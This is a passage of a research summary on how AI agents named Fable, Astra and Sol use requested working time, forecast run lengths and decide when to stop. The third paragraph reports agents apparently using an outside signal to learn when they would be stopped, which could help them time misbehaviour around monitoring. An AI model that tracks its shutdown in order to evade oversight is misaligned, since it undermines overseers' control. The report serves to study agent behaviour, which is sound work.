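| Typical factor by which a run missed it | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

Fable, an Anthropic model, mostly took as long as the task seemed to need. It usually worked longer than asked when the requested time was short and stopped well before the end when it was long, except on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. The differences between Fable and Astra remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's software, so they come mainly from the models.

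An agent can use all the requested time without working throughout. Of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, there were 14 in which the agent appeared to finish and then slept until the time was up, and 74 in which it went back over earlier work. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the longest period produced the same score as the shortest. But extra time sometimes helped. On one computer task, Fable scored 36 percent when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100 percent when asked to work for an hour.

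The agents were better at estimating how long a run had taken than at forecasting how long it would take. All three gave a median forecast of 15 minutes for the tasks, but when no duration was requested, the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's estimates after a run were typically off by 7 percent when it could see timestamps and other clues. Without them, Sol was off by a factor of 5.4 and the other two by a factor of about 2.6. Agents therefore seem to track time mainly by reading clocks and logs.

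Some agents may also look for information about when their runs will end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation that describes agents, believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, using an outside signal to find out when they would be stopped. Knowing the remaining time helps an agent plan its work, but could also help it decide when to misbehave. The researchers caution that neither stopping early nor sleeping shows that an agent is trying to avoid its monitors.

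Agents that could have gone on working indefinitely usually stopped within minutes. An agent might do this because it prefers to finish soon, or because it is indifferent to time and has learned to stop when the work looks complete. To tell these apart, researchers could offer an agent an extra check that raises its chance of success from 80 to 81 percent, and vary how long the check takes. If the agent accepts delays of up to ten hours and refuses longer ones, it discounts the completion of its task by about 0.12 percent an hour, provided the wait has no other drawback. If it accepts any delay when nothing is urgent, but refuses long ones when a patient is waiting for the result, it is responding to the patient's need rather than to a discount rate of its own.
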